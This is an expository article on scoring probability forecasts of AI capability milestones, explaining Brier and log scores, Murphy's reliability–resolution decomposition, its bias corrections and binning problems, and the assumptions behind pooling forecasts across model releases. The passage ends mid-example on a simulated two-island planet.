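# Checking probability forecasts of rare AI capability milestones across model releases

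## What is forecast, and what it means to check it

Forecasters now assign probabilities to many events in AI development, such as a system reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) before a given date, or proving a famous conjecture. Some are AI researchers, and others are "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Checking their forecasts means comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. Meteorologists have done this for decades and get a new outcome every day, but AI forecasters have only a modest number of outcomes, and the systems they forecast change from one release to the next.

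Each forecast gives the probability of a milestone, which is a yes/no event about AI capability with a stated test and a deadline, such as a score of at least 50% on a named benchmark by the end of a given year. A question about a milestone is settled once its outcome is known.

### One forecast and one outcome

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One milestone they forecast was an AI system achieving gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

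A 5% forecast would have fallen between the two groups' figures, and the result does not refute it, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The result can still shift trust between rival forecasts. It was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters' (8.6% divided by 2.3%), so a reader who began with equal trust in both groups should now favour the experts by that ratio, at least on this question. If no system had reached gold, the reader should have favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.07.

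The Olympiad question is also a selected example. The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of them settled when the institute did its analysis, and people retell this one because its outcome was a surprise. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So even when every stated 5% is right, someone who looks for a surprise among them afterwards will find one nearly two times in three.

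The Brier score and the log score both measure a forecast's error, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster states 5% and the event happens, the Brier score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the log score is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.05² = 0.0025 and −ln 0.95 = 0.051.

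| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.051 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.0074 | 2.45 | 0.090 |

Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster who believed 5% would expect a penalty of 0.05 + 0.9*q* and would do best to state zero.

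A proper score measures a forecast's accuracy, which is not quite the same as its usefulness. When a missed fog costs an airport far more than a false alarm, it may be useful to overstate the chance of fog on purpose, but *Forecast verification*, a web guide by meteorologists, cautions that squared-error scores penalise such forecasts harshly. Someone who forecasts dangerous AI capabilities in order to warn of them may also be tempted to overstate their probabilities, which would then turn out to be too high when checked.

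### Who decides that it happened

To score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened (1) or didn't (0). A question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, shows how much this decision matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy forecast AI progress alongside superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP asked how likely AI is to solve one of the problems or substantially assist in solving one. In *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

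In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and a co-author of the LEAP paper, about the same question. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% mostly reflected the prize rules rather than the mathematics. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had declared the problem solved, and he looked up its conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after publication in a qualifying outlet, and that the world's mathematicians generally accept the solution, which the institute judges at its sole discretion. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025.

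OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dated 8 September 2026, that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Scientific American judged that this solved the problem as the Clay institute had written it, but perhaps not the version many experts had in mind, because the proof needs "forcing" (an outside push on the fluid) and that version has none. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a Navier–Stokes paper without forcing. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct. The proofs rely on Lean, a program that checks every logical step, but a person must still confirm that the statement Lean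 checked is the real problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the two teams had yet reported doing so.

The event may well have happened, but the question is not settled. Two years from the earliest of these announcements is September 2028, so on Mayland's reading the 2027 question will resolve "no" even if every proof is correct. He would then get a Brier score of 0.0004 because he had read the rules. A forecaster who gave 60% because they foresaw machine-made proofs in 2026 would get a worse score, 0.36, despite having a better understanding of what AI could do.

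The panel also did not agree on what it was forecasting. An AI counts as having "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without the AI. LEAP found that respondents with high forecasts tended to read the phrase broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to read it narrowly. Mayland remarks that when a question is loosely worded, a hundred people may end up forecasting a hundred different questions.

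### Many forecasts together

A forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't occur. If 2040 arrives without a machine-assisted solution, the experts who said 60% will have seen an outcome they gave a 40% chance. A probability summarizes what a forecaster could know at the time. To judge whether it was a good summary, someone has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes and count how often each combination occurs. Statisticians call the pattern of these combinations the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes.

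*Forecast verification* gives an invented example of a year of rain forecasts. The forecaster said "rain" on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them (68%). The forecaster said "no rain" on the other 245 days, and it rained on 23 of them (9%). Over the whole year it rained on 105 of 365 days, so the base rate, which is the overall frequency of an event in a stated set of cases, was 29%.

Suppose the forecaster had instead given probabilities, stating 70% on the 120 days and 10% on the 245. They would have been close to the actual frequencies of rain and would have sorted wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who stated 29% every day would also have matched the overall frequency of rain, but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A third who stated 10% on the 120 days and 70% on the 245 would have sorted the days as well as the first, but with the probabilities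 reversed.

Checking forecasts therefore involves assessing two separate properties. Reliability, or calibration, is whether the stated probabilities were right on average, so that about one in ten of the events given 10% took place. Resolution is whether the forecasts distinguished likely cases from unlikely ones. To avoid confusion with this term, we call a question "settled" rather than "resolved" once its outcome is known. A Brier score averaged over many forecasts combines reliability and resolution, but simple algebra can separate them.

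Whether either property will hold for the next model is a different kind of question, because counting past cases can answer it only if we assume that future cases will resemble them. That assumption is the main difficulty for AI, though it is fairly safe for rain in one town from one year to the next.

### What a new model can change

The release of a new model can change AI progress itself, the forecaster, and the instrument. Progress changes if, for example, researchers use the model to build its successor, so that later milestones come at a pace that could not be predicted from the earlier record. Forecasters who have just been badly surprised revise their methods, and some may hand part of the work to the new model. The instrument is everything used to determine whether a model has reached a milestone: the version of the benchmark, the software around the model, the compute budget and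 the scoring rule. Mayland checked for a similar problem before estimating the share of American ride-hailing trips that vehicles with "Level 4" autonomy would provide. He looked at how stable the definition of Level 4 had been, since a change there could alter the answer without any change in the vehicles. If forecasts go wrong after a release, any or all of the three changes may be the cause, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone.

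### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

The forecasts that attract most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. LEAP's question is whether a majority of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability to such agreement before 2100. Supposing that it comes, the median expert put the probability at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065.

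*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of accuracy in predicting it. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such as AGI by 2020, have all resolved "no", and AGI's arrival will add only one "yes". The "no" results can count against forecasters who expected AGI early, but they cannot show that anyone can tell the years before AGI from the years after.

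Sarma and colleagues doubt that doing well on short-range, well-specified questions is a safe reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark within two years but badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence in general. The answer to the long-range question depends far more on definitions. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. There is also no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

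Forecasters may also be accurate in the short run because of habits that don't help with the long-run question. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can score well on such questions by expecting nothing unusual, but that habit doesn't help them estimate when a very unusual event would happen.

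There is little evidence so far on whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to the long run. In the tournament data, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither result proves that skill fails to carry over, because both compare accuracy with opinions about long-run outcomes that are not yet known. For now, though, a reader cannot choose between early and late dates for AGI by looking at who was right about last year's benchmarks. The tournament's next questions settle in 2030, which will allow a comparison of the same people's accuracy over about three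 years and about eight.

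## Reliability and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into terms for reliability, resolution, and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the events.

Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities for 100 milestones and all the outcomes are now known:

| Stated probability | Milestones | Happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
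| 40% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Of the 100 milestones, 14 happened, so the base rate was 14%. The forecaster's 5% was too low and their 40% was too high. They could still distinguish more likely milestones from less likely ones, because the 40% milestones happened at three times the rate of the 5% ones. Their average Brier score was (8 × 0.95² + 72 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.60² + 14 × 0.40²) / 100 = 0.1180.

### Splitting the Brier score

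Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reached the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same events:

- *p*, the forecasts as issued, with a score of *B*(*p*) = 0.1180
- *q*, the recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated probability with the frequency that followed it, so that 5% becomes 10% and 40% becomes 30%, with a score of *B*(*q*) = 0.1140
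- *r*, the base rate of 14% for every milestone, with a score of *B*(*r*) = 0.1204

Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

*B*(*p*) = [*B*(*p*) − *B*(*q*)] − [*B*(*r*) − *B*(*q*)] + *B*(*r*).

The reliability term is *B*(*p*) − *B*(*q*), the amount by which the score would have improved if the forecaster had stated the right frequency for each group. Resolution is *B*(*r*) − *B*(*q*), the amount by which those corrected forecasts beat the base rate. Uncertainty is *B*(*r*), the score of the base rate itself. For the 100 milestones,

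0.1180 = 0.0040 − 0.0064 + 0.1204.

A little algebra turns these differences into Murphy's formulas. Suppose the forecaster states the probability *P*ₖ in *n*ₖ of the *N* cases, and a fraction *f*ₖ of those events happen. By the same identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, anyone who stated *x* for that whole group would get an average score of

*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) + (*x* − *f*ₖ)².

The part *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) is the same for every *x*, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Only the squared distances from *f*ₖ remain. With *ō* for the base rate, and summing over the groups:

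- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0040
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *ō*)² = 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*) = 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204

A high reliability term means the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Because the name is confusing, Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest calling the term "miscalibration" instead.

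Uncertainty makes up nearly all of the score in this example. The forecaster beat the base rate by only 0.0024, or 2%. Uncertainty is 0.25 when half the events happen and shrinks towards zero as they become rarer, so if another forecaster scored 0.05 on a different set of milestones, that might only mean that fewer of them happened.

Forecasters usually plot this in a reliability diagram, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Perfectly reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here the 5% group lies above it, at 10%, and the 40% group lies below it, at 30%. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group. Resolution is the same average measured from a horizontal line at the base rate.

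The base rate has an advantage as a benchmark because nobody knows it until the events are over, but it can be easy to beat when outcomes follow a trend. Siegert points out that a sensible person without the forecasts would then use the trend instead. He tested this on 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score for continuous quantities. When he replaced the long-run average with a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. AI benchmark scores also tend to rise from year to year, so a forecaster who knows only that can appear to have resolution when compared with a long-run average.

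### A reliable forecaster and a well-informed one

Someone who stated 14% for each of the 100 milestones would have a reliability term of zero, no resolution and a score of 0.1204. A better-informed but far too cautious forecaster might state 1% for 80 milestones, of which 2 happen, and 5% for the other 20, of which 12 happen. Their resolution would be 0.0529, about eight times that of the original forecaster. But their reliability term would be 0.0607, so their score would be 0.1282, which is worse than the 0.1204 from stating 14% every time.

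A reader who knew to read this forecaster's "5%" as 60% and "1%" as 2.5% would score 0.0675. Without that correction, the reader would do better using the base rate. How useful the cautious forecaster is therefore depends on whether readers can learn the correction in time to use it.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) reports a similar case from practice. It compares forecasts of how much the price of US stock-index futures would vary from day to day between 2008 and 2022. A model that used trading data from within each day had an average score of 1.775, against 2.522 for a standard model (lower is better). The first model was better at distinguishing calm days from turbulent ones, but it failed a calibration test that the standard model passed. A bank supervisor who approved only models that pass such tests would reject the more accurate one.

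They also found that professional forecasters of US inflation and ordinary consumers were about equally well calibrated, but that the professionals were significantly better at telling high-inflation periods from low ones. Earlier comparisons had usually found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy, a score that blurred this advantage by mixing it with calibration.

### Resolution, discrimination and sharpness

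Resolution compares how often events happen after different forecasts, such as 5% and 40%. Discrimination, in its strict sense, compares the forecasts for events that happened with those for events that did not. In the 100-milestone example, the average forecast was 20% for the 14 milestones that happened and 10.7% for the 86 that did not.

Resolution and discrimination usually agree, and many statisticians use the words interchangeably. They differ for a forecaster who has everything backwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who states 0% for every event that happens and 100% for every event that does not. This forecaster has the worst possible discrimination under the strict definition, but the highest possible resolution, because the forecasts separate the two kinds of event perfectly and resolution in Murphy's formula does not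 depend on direction. The whole error appears in the reliability term, which is 1.

Sharpness usually means how far the forecasts spread out towards 0% and 100%, regardless of the outcomes. Someone who chooses between 0% and 100% by tossing a coin makes extremely sharp forecasts and can expect no resolution. But in an older split of the Brier score, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) attributes to Sanders, "sharpness" is uncertainty minus resolution (0.1140 in the example), and lower is better. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a sharpness value in a table of results.

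### What small samples do to the terms

Even if a forecaster's 5% is correct, 80 milestones usually won't produce exactly four events. Any departure from four counts as unreliability, because the formula squares the gap between forecast and frequency, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For independent events, a group of *n*ₖ forecasts at a correct probability *P*ₖ has an expected squared gap of *P*ₖ(1 − *P*ₖ)/*n*ₖ. A perfectly reliable forecaster who stated 5% eighty times and 40% twenty times would have an expected reliability term of (0.0475 + 0.24)/100 = 0.0029, not much less than the 0.0040 of the forecaster in the example.

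Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that Murphy's formulas on average overstate the reliability term and understate uncertainty. Resolution can err in either direction, since chance differences between the groups add to it, while measuring from the sample's own base rate takes a little away. They proved that no decomposition can be free of bias, but proposed one with less. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the chance scatter, (1/*N*) Σ *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)*n*ₖ/(*n*ₖ − 1), from both reliability and resolution. It then adds *ō*(1 − *ō*)/(*N* − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, so that the total stays the same. In the example it gives:

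| | Murphy's formulas | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0040 | 0.0009 |
| Resolution | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1204 | 0.1216 |
| Brier score | 0.1180 | 0.1180 |

The correction removes nearly four fifths of the apparent unreliability, but the corrected figures are still very rough. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a simulation of 250 forecasts whose true reliability term was 0.0338, repeated 100 times. Murphy's formula overestimated the term by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected formula underestimated it by 0.0012. But both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across trials, roughly four times the bias that the correction was meant to remove. AI forecasters seldom have as many as 250 settled questions.

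The bias also distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. In medicine, *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns that it can make a prediction model look less well calibrated for small groups of patients than for large ones, even when there is no real difference. Similarly, a forecaster with a hundred questions settled before a model release and ten after it may seem to have become less reliable only because fewer questions were settled after the release.

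### Grouping and wording

The example was easy because the forecaster used only two probabilities. Real forecasters state probabilities such as 2.3% and 8.6%, many of which occur only once. A group with one forecast has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, so the "recalibrated" forecasts are perfect, resolution equals uncertainty, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. These numbers don't measure the forecaster's skill. The usual remedy is to put nearby probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as one group.

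The results depend on the choice of bins. If a single bin from 0% to 50% held all 100 milestones, the average forecast would be 12% and the frequency 14%. The reliability term would fall from 0.0040 to 0.0004, because the low and high forecasts err in opposite directions and nearly offset each other. Resolution would be zero, since there would be no second group to compare. The three terms would add up to 0.1208, which differs from the Brier score.

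Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, explained the discrepancy. Binning ignores differences between forecasts in the same bin, so the full equation needs two more terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within bins and one for how closely they follow the outcomes there:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

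The covariance term includes a factor of 2 from expanding the square. With a single bin, the variance is 0.0196 and the covariance term is 0.0224. Adding the first to 0.1208 and subtracting the second gives the true score of 0.1180. Stephenson and colleagues found a much larger gap in 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. When they used only a few bins, the sum of the three usual terms exceeded the true score by up to 25%.

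They add the extra terms to resolution, because relabelling the probabilities cannot easily remove them. Siegert uses score differences, which include the terms in reliability instead. The data do not determine which choice is right, so two analysts can correctly report different reliability for the same forecasts. The method of recalibration matters even more. In another test with the 27 summers, Siegert used forecasts of whether each summer would be warmer than the last. The reliability term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a fitted smooth curve.

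The wording of the questions also affects the terms. "Will a system score 50% by December?" and "Will every system stay below 50% until December?" require the same knowledge, and a forecaster who gives 5% to one should give 95% to the other. The Brier score is the same either way. But if the organisers had reworded 40 of the 80 long shots like this, including four of the eight that happened, the base rate would be 46% instead of 14%. Resolution would be 21 times as high, rising from 0.0064 to 0.1344, although the forecaster knew no more than before. Uncertainty would rise by the same amount.

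Merkle and Hartman faced this problem with a geopolitical tournament whose questions, ranging from elections to epidemics, had no natural "event" in common. They reordered the answers at random many times and averaged the results. They also mention coding every question by whether the status quo changed, which suits milestones well because "the milestone was reached" can be the event for every question. With either method, a resolution figure is hard to interpret without the uncertainty of the same set of questions.

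### A curve instead of bins

Choosing bins is a problem even with rain forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a rainy season of daily forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams looked very different. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts did not solve the problem.

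Their own method needs no bins. It assumes only that events become no less frequent as the stated probability rises, and finds the curve of this kind that fits the outcomes best. The procedure, called pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and looks for places where the observed frequency falls. Suppose five milestones had forecasts of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the 5% and 40% ones happened. In order, the frequencies are

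0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

The 1 at the 5% forecast is higher than the 0 after it, so the procedure pools the two and gives each their average, ½. This is still higher than the 0 at the 20% forecast, so it pools all three and gives each ⅓. The frequencies are now

0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1.

The values no longer decrease at any point, so the procedure stops. The three pooled forecasts form a bin that the procedure derived from the data, so another analyst with the same data would get the same bin.

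These pooled frequencies can replace *q* in Siegert's equation. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting terms miscalibration and discrimination. They proved that neither term can be negative under any proper score, and that the decomposition is always exact. When the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as they do from 10% to 30% in the 100-milestone example, there is nothing to pool and the terms equal Murphy's. A forecaster whose observed frequencies fall as their forecasts rise no longer gets credit for this pattern, because the procedure pools all their forecasts into one group at the base rate, which makes their discrimination zero.

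In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, Dimitriadis and colleagues applied these terms to forecasts for Niamey. The European weather centre's system, which runs 52 simulations for each forecast, had a Brier score of 0.266. This was worse than the 0.234 for a simple reference forecast based on the local climate, and worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate. The European system had more discrimination than the climate forecast (0.044 against 0.032), but its greater miscalibration (0.066 against 0.022) more than cancelled that advantage.

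The new method cannot make up for a small sample. In the example with five milestones, the fitted curve gives 0% at the bottom and 100% at the top, each based on a single outcome. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) reports that such curves tend to overfit at both ends, and suggests merging the end group with its neighbour. The lower end matters most for rare milestones, because most of the forecasts lie there. If no milestone in the lowest group was reached, the curve gives 0%, and anyone who used that figure would get an infinite log score the first time such a milestone was reached.

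Dimitriadis and Puke prefer to fit a straight line for similar reasons. A line has only two quantities to estimate, so it is steadier, and they could work out how much the terms might vary by chance. But a line cannot capture errors that change in a more complicated way between low and high probabilities.

A reliability diagram therefore needs to show how much of the curve's deviation from the diagonal could be due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal by assuming that the forecasts are reliable, then repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and refitting the curve. If each of the 80 milestones in the example really had a 5% chance of happening, eight or more would happen about one time in twenty. That figure and the simplest kind of band both assume that outcomes are independent, so they can be badly wrong when one model release settles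 several questions at once.

### The same split for other scores

The Brier score is not special in allowing this split. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score, meaning one for which the honest probability is the only best answer, and to events with more than two outcomes. Let *s*(*p*, *q*) be the expected score of someone who states *p* when the true probability is *q*. The unavoidable part is *e*(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *q*), the expected score of someone who states the truth. The avoidable part is *d*(*p*, *q*) = *s*(*p*, *q*) − *s*(*q*, *q*), which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. If *f* is the true frequency of events after a forecast *p*, and *ō* is now the true base rate, then

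expected score = average *d*(*p*, *f*) − average *d*(*ō*, *f*) + *e*(*ō*),

which is again reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the Brier score *d*(*p*, *q*) is (*p* − *q*)², and Murphy's formulas follow. For the log score *d* is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

With the log score, the 100 forecasts have a reliability term of 0.0208, a resolution of 0.0227 and an uncertainty of 0.4050, for a total of 0.4031. The forecaster still beats the base rate, but by less than 0.5%. The two groups contribute equally to the Brier reliability term, but the 5% group accounts for about four fifths of the log reliability term. The log score heavily penalizes a forecast of 5% when the frequency is 10%, because the forecast is half the observed frequency.

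Bröcker also shows that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as a less-informed one under any of these scores. A forecaster is better informed than another if they could imitate the other by adding random noise to their own forecasts. When two experts know different things, usually neither is better informed in this sense, and which of them has more resolution may depend on the score. A better-informed forecaster can still get a worse overall score because of poor reliability.

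### Can recalibration repair a forecaster?

Zhu and Ebert, two meteorologists, state in a short guide that statistical methods can in principle always correct a forecast's reliability but cannot correct its resolution. If this held unconditionally, resolution would be the only property worth looking for in a forecaster, because anyone could correct the reliability afterwards.

Relabelling every 5% forecast as 10% doesn't change resolution, because the group still contains the same milestones and they happen just as often. Bröcker proved that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast based on the original alone, so doing better takes new information. Suppose all eight events in the 5% group came from 20 mathematics questions. An analyst who corrected those questions separately would raise resolution from 0.0064 to 0.0304, but only by using the subject of each question.

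The claim about reliability is true by construction for the cases that supplied the frequencies, but it is not certain for new ones. For new cases, *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that a monotone curve gives calibrated probabilities if it has enough data and each new case is drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones. AI forecasts may meet neither condition, because there may be too little data and the distribution may change.

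With too little data, the repair can make the forecasts worse. The new probabilities of 10% and 30% come from only 80 and 20 milestones, respectively. By the estimate of scatter used in Ferro and Fricker's correction, the error in these probabilities would add about 0.0031 to the average Brier score on another hundred milestones of the same kind. The corrected reliability term puts the gain from the repair at only 0.0009, so the forecaster should expect to score slightly worse with the repaired probabilities, even if nothing about AI or the forecaster changes.

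With thousands of past forecasts the sampling error would be negligible, but the curve could still go out of date. Suppose a surprising model release leads the forecaster to improve, so that the milestones they now give 5% and 40% happen 5% and 40% of the time. If the analyst kept changing 5% to 10% and 40% to 30%, the reliability term would rise from 0 to 0.0040, the same amount that these changes removed from the earlier record. A release could also make the 5% milestones as likely as the 40% ones, and the forecasts would then have no resolution, however the analyst changed the percentages.

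## What pooling forecasts assumes

The formulas for reliability and resolution treat a set of forecasts as one sample. Pooling puts forecasts from different times, or about different questions, into that sample. This helps when few milestones have settled, because a frequency based on 80 cases is steadier than one based on 8. But a pooled figure can be wrong for every release era it covers. A release era is the period between one frontier model release and the next one that changes what forecasters are predicting.

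### Independence, exchangeability, stationarity and ergodicity

Two outcomes are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, as with two throws of a die. Two milestones that depend on the same model are usually not independent, because a strong model is likely to reach both.

Outcomes are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability the same. Suppose one coin lands heads 2% of the time and another 18% of the time, and someone picks one at random and keeps tossing it without saying which it is. Each toss has a 10% chance of heads and the order makes no difference, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after a head on the first toss, the 18% coin is nine times as likely as the 2% coin to be the one picked, and the chance of a second head rises to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 16.4%.

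A series of forecasts and outcomes is stationary if any run of consecutive forecast-outcome pairs has the same joint distribution no matter when the run begins (Bröcker, 2020, *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*). Order can still matter. Rain comes in spells, so "wet, wet, dry, dry" is more probable than "wet, dry, wet, dry", and the days are not exchangeable. They can still be stationary if spells are as long and as common in one decade as in the next. Benchmark scores that climb every year are not stationary, because their distribution depends on the date.

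Ergodicity means that averages over time converge to expected values. The hidden coin is stationary but not ergodic, because its frequency of heads settles at 2% or 18%, not the expected 10%. Someone who says 10% before every toss gives the right probability for any single toss, but no record, however long, would confirm it. Bröcker therefore tests a stricter kind of reliability, in which the forecast must equal the event's probability given all earlier forecasts and outcomes. To meet it, the forecaster would have to use earlier tosses to infer which coin it is. We have only one history of AI progress, so if some early factor made progress fast, a longer record would not show how the same forecasters would have done had it been slow.

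Different claims about a record need different assumptions:

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The forecasts agreed this closely with the outcomes | Nothing further |
| Events given 10% happen about 10% of the time | The event frequency at each stated probability is constant |
| The forecasts separated likely milestones from unlikely ones | One reference base rate suits every case |
| The figures have this margin of error | Outcomes are independent, or the analyst knows how they depend on each other |
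| The forecasts will do as well on the next model | The pattern continues beyond the sample |

Stationarity is sufficient but not necessary for the second and third claims. If the process is also ergodic, the frequencies observed over a long record approach the true ones. The last claim requires that the next model's milestones be exchangeable with earlier ones, or that the process stay stationary after the release.

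Describing how past forecasts performed requires no assumption about what produced the outcomes. An average Brier score of 0.1180 over 100 milestones describes the forecasts for those milestones either way. Some statistical inference is also possible without assuming stability. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) constructs confidence intervals for the difference between two forecasters' average losses while letting each event's true probability vary, but those intervals apply only to the events in the record.

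### When errors cancel

A pooled reliability curve can stay on the diagonal even when the base rate changes a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives every milestone a probability of either 5% or 45%, and both figures are well calibrated before and after a model release. Before the release, 80 of 100 milestones get 5% and 20 get 45%, and 13 happen. The release brings many more milestones within reach, so of the next 100, only 20 get 5% and 80 get 45%, and 37 happen. In the pooled record, 5 of the 100 milestones given 5% happened, and 45 of the 100 given 45% happened. The pooled curve lies on the diagonal, as the curve for each period does, although the base rate rose from 13% to 37%.

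Now suppose another forecaster gives every milestone a 10% chance. Of 100 milestones before the release, 2 happen, and of 100 after it, 18 happen. Across both eras, 20 of 200 happen, which matches the 10% forecast, so the pooled reliability term is zero and the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal. Yet the forecast was five times the true rate in the first era and little more than half the true rate in the second. Within each era the reliability term is 0.08² = 0.0064.

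The Brier score averages 0.026 in the first era and 0.154 in the second. The combined score is 0.090, which is what a forecaster would expect if 10% had been right throughout, so the problem is not visible in it. Anyone who relied on the pooled diagram after the release would mistake an 18% chance for a 10% chance. Sorting the milestones by subject might not help, since the errors could cancel within each subject too. The analyst has to split the record at the date when the frequencies changed.

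### Two islands where nobody can forecast

Resolution is more fragile, because its formula compares every group with one base rate. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates the problem with a simulated planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Each island's daily maximum temperature is drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is +α on one island and −α on the other. The event to forecast is a maximum temperature above zero.

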